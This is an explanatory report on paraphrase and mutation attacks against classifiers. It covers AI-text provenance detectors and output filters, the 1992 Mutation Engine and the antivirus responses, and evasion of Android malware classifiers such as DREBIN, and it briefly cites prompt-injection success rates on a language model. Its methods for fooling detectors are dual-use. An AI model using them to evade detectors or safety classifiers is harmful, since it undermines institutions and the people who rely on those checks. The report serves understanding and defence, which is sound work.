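# Paraphrase and mutation attacks on classifiers that police AI-generated code and text

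## What these classifiers decide, and why rewriting can change the verdict

A paraphrase attack rewords a text to change a classifier's verdict while keeping the text's meaning. Mutation is the equivalent for programs, changing the code without changing what it does when it runs. Security researchers call both evasion, which means altering an item so that an already trained classifier gets it wrong. Evasion predates language models. Virus writers had mutation engines in the early 1990s, and by 2004 researchers had shown that altered messages could fool spam filters. Language models have made competent rewrites easier to produce and increased the number of classifiers that people have a reason to evade.

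In this report, a classifier, or detector, is a program that scores an item and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Three kinds matter here. Provenance detectors classify text or code as human-written or AI-generated. Universities run them on essays and editors run them on submissions; Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reported on writers who say the tools wrongly flagged their work. Code-safety classifiers, which include antivirus products and automated code reviewers, check whether code is malicious or contains a security flaw. Output filters check a user's requests to a language model, or the model's responses, and can block either.

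### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The vocabulary for measuring all three is the same. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, set it out for provenance detectors. Let *s* be the score, between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning "more likely AI". Let *y* be the truth, 1 for an AI text and 0 for a human one, and let τ be the threshold. Then:

- True positive rate: TPR(τ) = Pr[*s* ≥ τ | *y* = 1], the share of AI texts that the detector flags.
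- False positive rate: FPR(τ) = Pr[*s* ≥ τ | *y* = 0], the share of human texts that it flags.

For a code-safety classifier, "malicious" takes the place of "AI" and "harmless" takes the place of "human". The share of AI-generated or malicious samples that a classifier misses is 1 minus its true positive rate (1 − TPR).

Raising the threshold lowers both rates, or at best leaves one unchanged, so the right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution start with a cap on false accusations, say 0.5% of human texts, adjust each detector's threshold to meet it, and then compare how much AI text each one catches. They also computed the threshold that gave each detector the widest gap between TPR and FPR, and the results varied widely. For the commercial detector Pangram, the best threshold was 0.0021 on restaurant reviews and 1.0000 on novels. This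 is probably partly because, when a detector separates the two classes almost perfectly, any threshold in the wide gap between their scores works about equally well. Still, a raw score of 0.9 shouldn't be read as a 90% chance that a machine wrote the text.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores above a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it can be misleading for judging attacks. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran nine detectors on AI texts before and after an automatic paraphrase. AUROC rose for five of the nine, while the TPR at a threshold set for 1% FPR fell for all nine. For Binoculars, an open detector that compares how two language models rate the wording of a text, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while the TPR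 fell from 0.74 to 0.68.

Paraphrasing can raise a detector's AUROC while lowering its TPR at 1% FPR. AUROC compares every AI text with every human one, while the TPR at 1% FPR depends only on how many AI texts score above the cutoff that 1% of human texts exceed. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made the AI scores more uniform. AUROC rises when low-scoring AI texts move above the typical human text, and TPR falls when high-scoring ones drop below the cutoff. The drop in TPR matters more to a teacher or platform that acts on flags.

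It also matters that the threshold stays fixed. Some evaluations refit it after every attack, and Shill and Nandi object that such a test cannot show a change in the false positive rate. The operator of a deployed detector cannot refit the threshold this way, because they do not know which texts someone has altered.

### Why a rewrite moves the score

These classifiers infer the property they are meant to detect from features that correlated with it in their training data, rather than observing it directly. Such features include how predictable the words are, which constructions recur, and which instruction sequences appear in known malware. A rewrite can change these features without changing the property.

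Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the idea more exact. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label in ordinary data. A useful feature is non-robust if an adversary can flip that correlation so the feature points to the wrong label. Training for accuracy favors such features because no adversary is altering the training data. The theory comes from image recognition and does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues mention a construction that fools classifiers without exploiting non-robust features. The basic point may need less theory for text and code, because word choice and variable names are on the surface and anyone can change them.

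Text and code constrain an attacker in a way that images do not. An attacker can change thousands of pixel values in an image by amounts too small to see, but words and program instructions can only be changed in whole units. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that altered text has to preserve meaning and altered programs have to follow the rules of their domain, so methods borrowed from images tend to produce infeasible examples. For a long time this gave defenders some protection, because it took skill or special tools to produce a rewrite that still read well or still ran. Language models weaken that protection because they can produce fluent text with a given meaning.

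How much a rewrite changes the score depends on which features the classifier uses. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026), the same paraphrasing barely affected a trained classifier built on the RoBERTa language model, or another that used general text features, but it lowered Binoculars' F1 score by 0.196. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are right. A combination of all three had the best F1 before paraphrasing, at 0.81, but fell to 0.67, because combining features doesn't protect a detector that relies on a fragile one.

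The three jobs also differ in how much evidence a classifier can use besides surface form. Whether a program is malicious depends on its behaviour, which a mutation preserves by definition, so a classifier that could work out what the code does could ignore how it looks. An output filter can similarly use the meaning of the text. Provenance depends on how the text was produced. Two identical sentences can have different authors, and an essay's argument doesn't establish who wrote it, so a provenance detector that sees only the finished text must rely on traces of style.

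Enough rewriting can even change which label is correct. Jabarian and Imas point to a text that a model wrote outright, a non-native speaker's draft that a model rephrased, and a text whose grammar an app corrected. Institutions may reasonably want to treat these differently, but a score with one cutoff cannot distinguish all three.

### What the attacker knows

NIST sorts attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the model's design and its parameters. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study this case mainly to find out how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may have query access, which lets them submit items and see the results. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for instance, know the design but not the parameters.

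An attacker who sees a classifier's scores can tell whether each change helped a little, and so learns much more from each query than one who sees only "flagged" or "not flagged". Even so, NIST reports that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, shows its AI verdict to instructors but not to students. This is quite a strong security measure, because students cannot test drafts against the detector their instructor will use. But it also hides the verdict from students who are falsely accused, and Washington State University counted the restriction among its reasons for dropping the product. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo from the provost's office, Davis (2026) complains that students cannot learn of a problem, or raise it with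 the instructor, before the report arrives.

An attacker with no access to the target can use transfer, in which an item altered to fool one classifier also fools another. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task draw partly overlapping boundaries between the classes. Success depends on how fragile the target is and how complex the attacker's stand-in model is. NIST describes researchers who got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a stand-in model and applying what they learned from it to the real system. Actual criminals may use simpler methods. In a case study of a commercial phishing detector, analysts reviewed 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

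Defenders usually respond with adversarial training, in which they generate altered items, label them correctly and train the classifier on them so that it learns to ignore the alterations. NIST counts this among the few defences that have held up, but it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered items. Training against stronger attacks produces a more robust model, so a defender who trains against weak rewrites should expect weak protection. Researchers have repeatedly announced defences after testing them only on known attacks, and others have then broken them with attacks designed for the purpose; one team defeated 13 defences in a single project. Another approach, randomized smoothing, comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee covers small numerical changes to an input, and a paraphrase that replaces whole sentences is not small in that sense.

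### What evasion does to a flag

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are AI-written, and its detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The detector flags 900 of the AI essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 90 of its 990 flags, or about 9%, are wrong.

If the students who used AI now run their essays through a rewriting tool and the TPR falls to 30%, the detector flags 300 AI essays and the same 90 human ones. Of those 390 flags, 23% are wrong. The honest students' essays and the FPR haven't changed, yet each flag is much weaker evidence. Evasion lets more AI essays through (700, up from 100) and, less obviously, raises the share of flagged students who are innocent.

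In general, if π is the share of AI essays, the share of flags that are wrong is

FPR × (1 − π) / [FPR × (1 − π) + TPR × π].

The result is sensitive to π, the base rate. The table keeps the FPR at 1% and varies the other two.

| AI-written essays per 10,000 | False flags | Flags that are wrong at 90% TPR | Flags that are wrong at 30% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97 | 26% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 23% |
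| 1,500 | 85 | 6% | 16% |

These base rates are plausible. Turnitin (2026) put the share of essays with more than 80% AI writing at about 3% when it launched its detector in April 2023 and at about 15% since October 2025. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) gives the share of student work above the same threshold as 9.8% in the UK, 10.2% in Australia and 19.4% in the United States. These figures are good enough for orders of magnitude, but they count what Turnitin's own software flagged, so they include its false positives and leave out whatever evaded it. The 3% and the 15% also come from different versions of the detector.

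Universities have done a simpler version of this calculation. Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) applied Turnitin's claimed 1% FPR to the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022 and got about 750 false flags. Davis did the same with Washington State's 148,547 assessments from autumn 2024 and got about 1,485. The FPR applies only to human-written work, but this barely changes Vanderbilt's figure because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. If one in ten of Washington State's assessments was AI-written, its figure would still be about 1,340.

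Davis also reports that a third of the university's hearings over AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was a detector result. This shows that the hearing board declined to treat a flag as proof, a decision the arithmetic above supports. It doesn't measure how often the detector was wrong.

The worked example favors detectors by holding the FPR fixed, as if only AI text ever went through a rewriting tool. People also run their own writing through grammar checkers and formatting software, and Shill and Nandi found that altering human text can greatly increase false flags. In their worst case on one collection of texts, inserting invisible characters led a detector to flag 98% of human documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Removing the characters brought the rate back to 1%.

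### A hundred variants

Language models can produce hundreds of rewrites. Suppose a classifier catches any given variant with probability 0.99, and an attacker makes 100 variants. If the verdicts were independent, the chance of catching them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance that at least one passes would be 63%. With 300 variants, it would be 95%. Under this assumption, an attacker who made enough variants would almost certainly get one past any imperfect classifier.

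The assumption of independence is weak, because a hundred rewrites of one item by one model share most of their traits. The content is the same, the structure is similar, and the rewriting tool may leave its own marks. Shill and Nandi conclude that their paraphraser added its own signature to the text without removing the original generator's. A classifier that has learned one trait common to all the variants catches all of them.

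At the opposite extreme from independence, the 1% of misses comes entirely from a few items whose every variant passes, while every variant of every other item is caught. Making 100 variants of a random item then leaves the attacker's chance of success at 1%. Real cases fall somewhere between 1% and 63%, and the single-variant catch rate is not enough to determine where. Shared traits can also help the attacker. If one variant passes because the classifier misses a trait that all the variants share, the rest will probably pass too.

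Measurements of repeated attacks on language models give some idea of the gap, though they concern prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and not rewriting to evade a classifier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for a model that Anthropic released in late 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independence would predict about 38% at ten, which is close, and 99% at a hundred, which is not. (That the 63% matches the figure in the calculation above is a coincidence.)

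The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw something similar with an older model. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, making 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%. That calculation overestimates the attacker's success whenever tasks differ in difficulty, and these differed widely. Repeated attempts still raised the success rate in both tests, more than tenfold in the first, so a defender who reports only the single-attempt rate considerably understates the risk.

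All of this assumes that the attacker can make many attempts. A student who has 100 versions of an essay but cannot test them against the detector can hand in only one, so the other 99 do not help. A service that returns verdicts can limit how many each account receives. With five tries, the attacker's chance of success is about 5% even if the tries are fully independent. A run of near-identical submissions is also more conspicuous than a single one, so an operator who keeps logs can find the attacker by the search itself. These limits are much less effective against someone who can send a different variant to every target and needs only one to get through, which is roughly a virus writer's position.

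## The 1992 Mutation Engine and the antivirus response

The first antivirus scanners searched the files on a disk for a virus's signature, a run of bytes found in every copy of the virus. A researcher chose the signature by taking apart a sample. According to *The Shape Shifters*, a 1993 tutorial in the British trade journal Virus Bulletin, a good signature must also be unlikely to appear in any other program. Sixteen bytes were usually enough for the 16-bit programs of the time (Konstantinou, *Metamorphic Virus*, 2008).

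Signatures are quick to check and rarely wrong, but they do sometimes flag clean files. In June 1992 an update to Norton AntiVirus began reporting the "Wonder-2" virus in files from Borland's C++ compiler and a typing tutor, according to a reader of VIRUS-L Digest (1992), a moderated mailing list on viruses. A more basic weakness is that a signature works only while every copy of the virus has the same bytes in the same order.

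### Removing the fixed pattern

Cascade, a virus that appeared in 1988, encrypted all of its code except a short routine, the decryptor, which decrypted the rest when an infected program ran. *A Brief History of PC Viruses* notes that scanners therefore had to take their signature from the first couple of dozen bytes. They could still find Cascade because its decryptor never changed. But several viruses can share a decryptor, so a match did not always show which virus was present, and repair software needs to know that.

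In 1990, Mark Washburn wrote 1260, a virus that varied its decryptor as well as its encrypted body. It shuffled the decryptor's instructions and added others that had no effect. Konstantinou reports that the longest run of bytes common to all infected files was three, far too short for a signature. Code that re-encrypts a constant body under a changing decryptor is called polymorphic.

The Tequila and Maltese Amoeba viruses had already caused the first widespread polymorphic infections in 1991, according to *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*. By the end of that year there were a few dozen polymorphic viruses. According to *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*, each took a researcher at an antivirus company more than a few hours. Most products could detect an ordinary virus by adding a line to a list, but they needed new program code for a polymorphic one, which meant more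 bugs and testing.

### What Dark Avenger's engine added

Before the Mutation Engine (MtE), anyone who wanted a polymorphic virus had to work out the polymorphism themselves. MtE, written by a Bulgarian known only as Dark Avenger, was a ready-made module that other people could attach to their own viruses. It came with documentation and a simple example virus named Dedicated. Users still had to be able to write a virus in assembly language (Virus Bulletin, September 1992), but they did not need to understand how the engine worked.

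The Virus Construction Set, an older kit from 1990, let people with no programming knowledge generate viruses, but every virus it made was 1,077 bytes long and a single signature caught them all. MtE made signature detection harder because it could give even a simple virus billions of different appearances.

The engine dates from 1992, the year Beaucamps (2007) gives in *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses*. Konstantinou gives 1991, probably because Dark Avenger announced the engine before releasing it. According to *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*, he threatened in 1991 to produce a virus with 4,000,000,000 forms, and the engine followed in January 1992. Reports from the time also support the 1992 date. The virus writers' magazine 40Hex (1992) reprinted a message of 10 February 1992 in which the researcher Vesselin Bontchev confirmed that the "long-rumored" engine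 was real and circulating on bulletin boards where people traded viruses. That May, The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* described it as released earlier in the year.

### Bontchev's tests

Bontchev, who worked at the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, generated about 9,469 mutations and tested scanners on them, posting results to VIRUS-L as new scanner versions arrived. These numbers come from his post of 5 June 1992, and the percentages are calculated from them.

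| Scanner | Mutations missed | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| FindVirus 4.15 | 744 | 92.1% |
| Virex 2.3 | 664 | 93.0% |
| F-Prot 2.03a | 13 | 99.86% |
| McAfee SCAN 89-B | 4 | 99.96% |
| FindVirus 4.19 | 1 | 99.99% |
| UTScan 23.00.12 | 0 | 100% |
| Digital Dispatch's detector | 0 | 100% |

A bulletin in McAfee's name advertised the SCAN result as 99.95% effectiveness, which annoyed Bontchev. McAfee told him it had not issued the bulletin. Bontchev considered SCAN to have failed, along with every other scanner that missed even one mutation. He argued that a 90% detection rate was acceptable across all known viruses, but that a scanner had to detect every instance of a particular virus to count as detecting it.

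This matters because a single missed file can reinfect the rest. Suppose a virus has infected 1,000 files. The engine varies each copy at random, so the copies can reasonably be treated as independent. At SCAN's miss rate, the chance that at least one escapes detection is about 34%.

*Hunting For Metamorphic*, by the Symantec researchers Ször and Ferrie, describes a slower version of the problem. According to the paper, scanners in Bontchev's tests missed as many as 10% of infected files. When a user replaces the flagged files from clean backups, the surviving virus infects them again with fresh mutations, some of which the scanner also misses. Files with undetected infections are never cleaned, so they accumulate. If every clean file is reinfected between scans, the share of files with an undetected infection after *k* rounds is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 10% after one round, 65% after ten and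 90% after 22. Eventually the whole machine is infected and the scanner reports nothing. At SCAN's miss rate, reaching 65% would take roughly 2,500 rounds, so the argument applies mainly to scanners with detection rates near 92%.

The September 1992 editorial in Virus Bulletin set out the opposing view, which it called lazier. On this view, 99% detection or even less is enough, because a handful of flagged files shows that the machine is infected, and the user should then delete every program on it and restore from clean masters. The two views differ on whether the scanner is for cleaning a machine or for detecting that it is infected. A scanner that catches 92% of copies is poor for cleaning but excellent for detecting an infection. With ten infected files on a disk, the chance that it flags none of them is about one in a hundred billion.

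In another test that June, Virus Bulletin ran scanners on 150 files infected with polymorphic viruses and got very uneven results. ViScan caught all of them, TBScan 93%, Central Point's product 60% and UTScan 13%. The test set had barely changed since October 1991. The test used version 19.04 of UTScan, and version 23 was the first full scanner to catch all of Bontchev's mutations.

Yetiser (1992), in *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review*, tested SCAN 91 and F-PROT 2.04 on 1,000 infections by each of two MtE viruses, Dedicated and Pogue. Both products caught every copy of Dedicated. On Pogue, F-PROT missed three, and each product gave the wrong name to more than 60. F-PROT's quick-scan mode missed every mutation, so the same product could score nearly 100% or 0% depending on the scan mode. SCAN's perfect result on Dedicated doesn't settle whether Bontchev, who was still failing version 91 in June,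 was too harsh, because a scanner with version 89-B's miss rate would catch all 1,000 copies about two times in three.

### How many samples are enough?

Fridrik Skulason, F-PROT's author and the technical editor of Virus Bulletin, tested his scanner by brute force. He generated slightly more than a million MtE samples overnight, 255 at a time, and the scanner caught them all. The journal noted that this proved only that a miss was very unlikely. With no misses in a million random trials, one can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about three in a million. If the engine has four billion equally likely forms, the scanner could still miss up to 12,000 of them.

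Bontchev accepted that testing could only prove a scanner unreliable. Replying on the same list, Stolz (1992) agreed but thought it might be possible to prove a scanner reliable by analysing the engine. Researchers had the engine, so they could work out its algorithm, derive the set of all decryptors it could produce, and design a detector that provably recognised every one. The set had to be finite because a deterministic program has only finitely many starting states. Stolz expected deriving the set to be the hardest step because no standard method existed for it.

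Bontchev's results are weak evidence that this was the better approach. The Digital Dispatch detector missed nothing, and its author told Bontchev that it rested on a full analysis of what the engine could generate. Bontchev did not know how UTScan worked. The remaining scanners all missed something, and they seemed to him to use rules of thumb.

### Recognising the engine's own output

These detectors all looked for the engine and ignored the virus inside. In May 1992, The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* reported that Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, had found he could detect infections this way. MtE's decryptors shared no usable run of bytes, but because one program generated them all, they had patterns in common. Scanner developers looked for these patterns in the structure of the code and in the relative frequency of different instructions. According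 to *The Shape Shifters*, an experienced person could recognize an MtE infection at a glance, but writing a program to do so reliably was difficult.

The method had a large side benefit for defenders, because a detector built for one MtE virus usually worked on the next. A virus writer who used the engine replaced their virus's own signature with one that every antivirus company was already studying. When a new MtE virus called Cryptlab appeared in the summer of 1992, Virus Bulletin noted in its listing that programs already able to detect MtE should have no trouble with it.

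Experts had expected a flood of MtE viruses. Botezatu (2008), in *From Michelangelo to Self-Mutating Engine*, says it never came because virus writers realised that one detector would catch all the engine's derivatives. According to a later introduction to Yetiser's report, 33 viruses used MtE. By comparison, Bontchev's collection held about 1,300 virus variants in June 1992. According to *1992 Michelangelo*, the better antivirus companies had very quickly shipped a detector that caught 90 to 99% of instances, followed by one that caught 100%.

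Recognising the engine still did not identify the virus that used it, which mattered to anyone who wanted to repair an infected file. Antivirus developers also had to repeat the work for each new engine, and by 1993 there were at least two more, the Trident Polymorphic Engine and the NuKE Encryption Device.

### Letting the virus decrypt itself

A more general antivirus method relied on the fact that every polymorphic virus of the period had to decrypt its body before it could do anything. The decrypted body was the same every time, however much the decryptor varied.

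So scanners began to run suspect programs in an emulator, a simulated computer that keeps the program from affecting the real one. Beaucamps credits the Russian researcher Eugene Kaspersky with working out the technique in 1992. The scanner lets the program run for a set number of instructions and inspects the simulated memory, either periodically or at the end. If the program is a polymorphic virus, its decrypted body should by then be in memory, where the scanner can match it against an ordinary signature. *The Shape Shifters* describes an early commercial version, Alan Solomon's Generic Decryption Engine, and notes that once the virus was decrypted, detection was trivial and carried very little risk of a false alarm.

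Emulation made the decryptor's appearance irrelevant, and one emulator could handle many engines. Scanners could keep using signatures because emulation gave them something constant to match again. Ször and Ferrie write that scanners with an emulator looked as if they were on steroids compared with those without one.

Emulation was slow. Konstantinou notes that emulating a long decryptor could take several minutes, and a scanner may have thousands of files to check. Virus writers wrote decryptors that wasted time until the emulator gave up, or that behaved differently when they found signs of one. Beaucamps points out that a scanner can't monopolize the machine it protects, while the attacker has no such limit on effort.

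Solomon was nonetheless confident. In *The Shape Shifters* he compared detection to a game of naming the highest number, which the player who goes second always wins. The comparison fits MtE, but as Beaucamps observes, analysts need a few hours or a day to respond, and a well-made virus can spread very widely in that time.

### Metamorphic viruses

Metamorphic code rewrites the body itself, so there is nothing constant to decrypt. Ször and Ferrie quote their colleague Igor Muttik's definition: "Metamorphics are body-polymorphics." A scanner can capture the constant body of a polymorphic virus at some point during execution, but a fully metamorphic virus has no constant body to capture, because its code changes from one generation to the next in memory as well as on disk.

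The number of possible variants is a poor guide to how hard such a virus is to detect. Ször and Ferrie describe two viruses that reordered their subroutines. BadBoy, a DOS virus, had eight subroutines, which allowed 8! or 40,320 orderings. Ghost, a Windows virus from 2000, had ten, which allowed 3,628,800. Signatures could detect both because the code inside each subroutine did not change. Zperm, also from 2000, altered its code at a finer scale and left no usable pattern in files or in memory.

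Defenders responded partly by normalising code, which means stripping out or standardising whatever can vary without changing what the program does, and comparing what remains. The idea was older than the Windows metamorphic viruses. Konstantinou describes scanners that skipped instructions with no effect, and a Kaspersky method that reduced viruses written in document macros to a skeleton by discarding white space and inessential statements. Normalising undoes a mutation even if the defender doesn't know which variant it produced, but it works only for kinds of variation the defender has anticipated.

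The structure of metamorphic viruses helped defenders somewhat, because a virus that rewrites itself in every generation has to analyse its own rewritten code before it can rewrite it again. Konstantinou cites researchers who call this loop the metamorphic virus's Achilles' heel. If the virus can analyse its mutated form, a scanner should in principle be able to as well.

The other response was to watch what a program did instead of examining the form of its code. Yetiser had recommended something close to this in 1992. A virus usually has to modify other programs to spread, so an integrity checker, which records the state of files and reports changes, can catch a virus that nobody has analysed yet. Emulators let scanners look for suspicious actions as well as known virus bodies. Mutation affects these methods much less, but they raise more false alarms because legitimate software also changes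 files. Konstantinou considers false positives a big problem for rules about suspicious code and behaviour. According to Ször and Ferrie, integrity checking and behaviour blocking never became as popular as scanners.

Metamorphic viruses were rare and very hard to write. Konstantinou quotes a virus writer known as Benny, who listed seven components that a good metamorphic engine needed and admitted that he did not know how to solve some of the problems. As of January 2008, Konstantinou knew of no real metamorphic virus in the wild since Simile in 2002.

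### What no detector can do

Virus detection has a theoretical limit that was known before the Mutation Engine. Cohen (1984) showed in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself into them. He published the work more widely in *Computer Viruses* (1987).

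The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a perfect detector D exists, which takes any program and always answers "virus" or "not a virus" correctly. Now write a program P that contains D, runs D on P itself, and does the opposite of what the answer implies:

- If D answers "virus", P infects nothing. Then P is not a virus, and D was wrong.
- If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs. Then P is a virus, and D was wrong again.

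D is wrong either way, so no perfect detector can exist. The argument doesn't depend on mutation or on how sophisticated D is, and it applies to detection by behaviour as much as by appearance. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review such results and list other undecidable problems, including whether a program unpacks hidden code as it runs and whether it has behaviour that appears only when triggered, both of which come up every day in emulation and behaviour monitoring.

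Cohen's result rules out only a detector that always answers and is never wrong about any possible program. A detector that sometimes errs or sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible. A detector's error rate on the programs people actually run has to be measured.

The result also does not rule out perfect detection of one particular virus or engine. Stolz's proposal was consistent with it because the engine's possible outputs formed a finite set that researchers could study. According to Bontchev, Cohen agreed that anything below 100% detection of a particular virus was unacceptable. Perfect detection may still require a lot of computation. Beaucamps cites a proof that detecting polymorphic viruses of bounded length is NP-complete, so the problem is solvable in principle but has no known method that is fast in every case.

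### Variants in bulk

In September 1992, Virus Bulletin described researchers' fear of receiving a diskette in the post with a thousand or so new viruses, all made in a single weekend. Two new virus-making kits, VCL and PS-MPC, had made this plausible. The viruses they made were simple, and a signature could catch any one of them, but a single signature for everything the kits might produce was impractical. Scanners that looked for suspicious features caught all the viruses the kits had created by then.

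The lasting problem was the volume of malware. Selcuk and colleagues write that the number of malicious programs reaching security companies multiplied year after year. Malware distributors eventually moved the mutation onto their own web servers, which can give each visitor a different file. A signature taken from one victim's copy may then fail to match anyone else's.

This arrangement also took away an advantage defenders had in 1992. Dark Avenger gave his engine away, so antivirus companies could get a copy, generate as many samples as they liked and study what the samples had in common. Mutation had defeated the fixed byte pattern, but the engine left regularities in everything it produced, and defenders could look for those instead. When the engine stays on a distributor's server, its output may be just as regular, but defenders have to find the regularities in whatever files they can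 collect.

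## Android malware classifiers and attacks on real programs

Machine learning automates the search for regularities in collected malware. An analyst no longer has to choose a signature, because a training algorithm compares many thousands of malicious and harmless files and works out which traits separate them. Much of the research on evading such classifiers concerns Android apps, and its usual target is DREBIN, a detector from 2014. DREBIN inspects an app without running it and records which of several thousand traits it has, such as permissions, calls to system functions and network addresses. Each trait, or feature, becomes a 1 if present and a 0 if absent. DREBIN then adds up weights that it learned in training:

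score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Positive weights count towards "malicious" and negative weights towards "harmless". DREBIN flags the app if the total is above zero. This kind of classifier is called a linear support vector machine (SVM).

In theory, an attacker can evade a classifier by finding the features with the most negative weights and switching them from 0 to 1. In *Realizable Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) tried this on feature values alone, without changing the programs themselves. Switching on at most 20 features made their Android and Windows classifiers misclassify more than 95% of malware. To use such an attack on a phone, an attacker would still have to produce an installable app with the altered features.

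### From feature numbers back to a program

A malware classifier works on a summary of the program. If *z* is the app and φ is the step that extracts its features, the classifier receives only *x* = φ(*z*). An attacker who has calculated an *x* that evades the classifier still has to build a working app with those features. This is hard because many different apps share the same *x*, some values of *x* match no working app, and there is no general way to run φ backwards. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It doesn't arise for an image classifier that works directly on pixel values, because an attacker who has calculated the new values has already made the image.

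Attackers who alter Android malware to evade a classifier can't change its features freely. Removing a feature may break the malware. For example, an app that makes money by texting premium numbers needs permission to send texts. Attackers therefore mostly add features, which means adding real code that has them.

Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the standard account of what a real attack has to achieve. (This is the extended journal version; Fabio Pierazzi and co-authors released the first in 2019.) The "problem space" is the world of actual programs, as opposed to the "feature space" of numbers. An attack in the problem space has to satisfy four constraints:

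- Available transformations: the attacker can use only changes they are able to make. Someone who has a finished app without its source code may be able to add a component but unable to redesign the app.
- Preserved semantics: the program must still do its job. A banking trojan that no longer steals passwords has not evaded anything in a useful sense.
- Plausibility: the result should pass for a real app if a person looks at it. A torch app that asks for forty permissions would not.
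- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive whatever cleaning the defender does before classification. If the defender strips out unused code, an attack that consists of obviously unused code disappears. The journal version calls this constraint "absent artifacts", meaning that the attack should leave no telltale traces.

Satisfying these constraints also introduces features the attacker wasn't seeking, called side-effect features in the framework. Code taken from another app rarely works without supporting code, which has features of its own. If *x* is the original app's features, δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η is the side-effect features, the altered app has features *x* + δ + η.

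Suppose an app has a score of +1.0 and the attacker wants to add a feature with a weight of −1.2. That feature alone would bring the score to −0.2, and DREBIN would let the app through. But if the supporting code adds features worth +0.3, the score ends at +0.1 and DREBIN still flags the app. The supporting code could just as well have lowered the score. The attacker usually can't calculate these side effects exactly in advance, so a problem-space attack involves some trial and error.

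The framework also includes two theorems. An attack on real programs can exist only if there is an attack on their feature values that stays within the limits of the domain. It is certain to exist if the attacker can also change any feature by any amount. Images come close to meeting this second condition, but malware doesn't, so an attack on malware's feature values doesn't prove that an attack on real programs exists. Researchers have to build the programs to find out.

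### DREBIN and its hardened version

The attack in the 2019 version added code from harmless apps to malicious ones without removing any. It targeted DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a variant of DREBIN designed to resist evasion. Sec-SVM limits the size of each weight so that its decisions depend on many features and an attacker has to change more of them.

Labaca-Castro and colleagues, who reused the dataset, give its size as 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. (The abstract of the journal version has 150,000 apps "from 2016 and 2018".) Two thirds went into training. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the rest, DREBIN flagged 5,330 (90%) before any attack. Sec-SVM flagged 4,108 (69%), so its resistance to attack came with a lower detection rate on unmodified malware.

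Cortellazzi and colleagues then altered the flagged apps in a white-box attack, which had a 100% success rate against both classifiers. Adding the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. They conclude that "adversarial-malware as a service" is a realistic threat.

The 100% figure excludes apps on which the modification software crashed, and it is a worst case because the attack was white-box. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which showed that the apps had not obviously broken, but they relied mainly on how they had built the changes to claim that the malicious functions still worked.

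Still, the result is bad for Sec-SVM. It forced the attack to change more features, as its designers intended, but this helped little because one piece of borrowed code can change many features at once, and the altered apps still had mostly ordinary statistics for things like size. Sec-SVM's original evaluation had measured the attacker's effort by counting changed features, which is a poor measure when the attacker edits programs instead of editing the feature values directly.

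One could instead design the classifier so that adding features never lowers the score, which would make a purely additive attack useless. An earlier Windows classifier built this way lost 13% of its detection rate on average and produced many false positives.

### One change for many apps

The 2019 attack worked out a separate set of additions for each app. Labaca-Castro and colleagues asked whether one fixed change could work on many apps, which would suit criminals who charge to make other people's malware undetectable. They measured the universal evasion rate, the share of originally detected malware that the classifier misses after the same change is applied to every app.

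Against DREBIN, the best single change let 4,413 of 4,503 malicious apps (98%) evade detection, and two changes let all of them evade it. Five additions picked at random from the researchers' collection had a median evasion rate above 90%, so the attacker didn't need to know the classifier well.

This is because DREBIN's weights in the formula above are the same for every app, and the features it most strongly associates with harmless apps are rare in malware. Nearly every malicious app therefore lacks the same features and benefits from adding them, so a tailored attack makes much the same change as a universal one.

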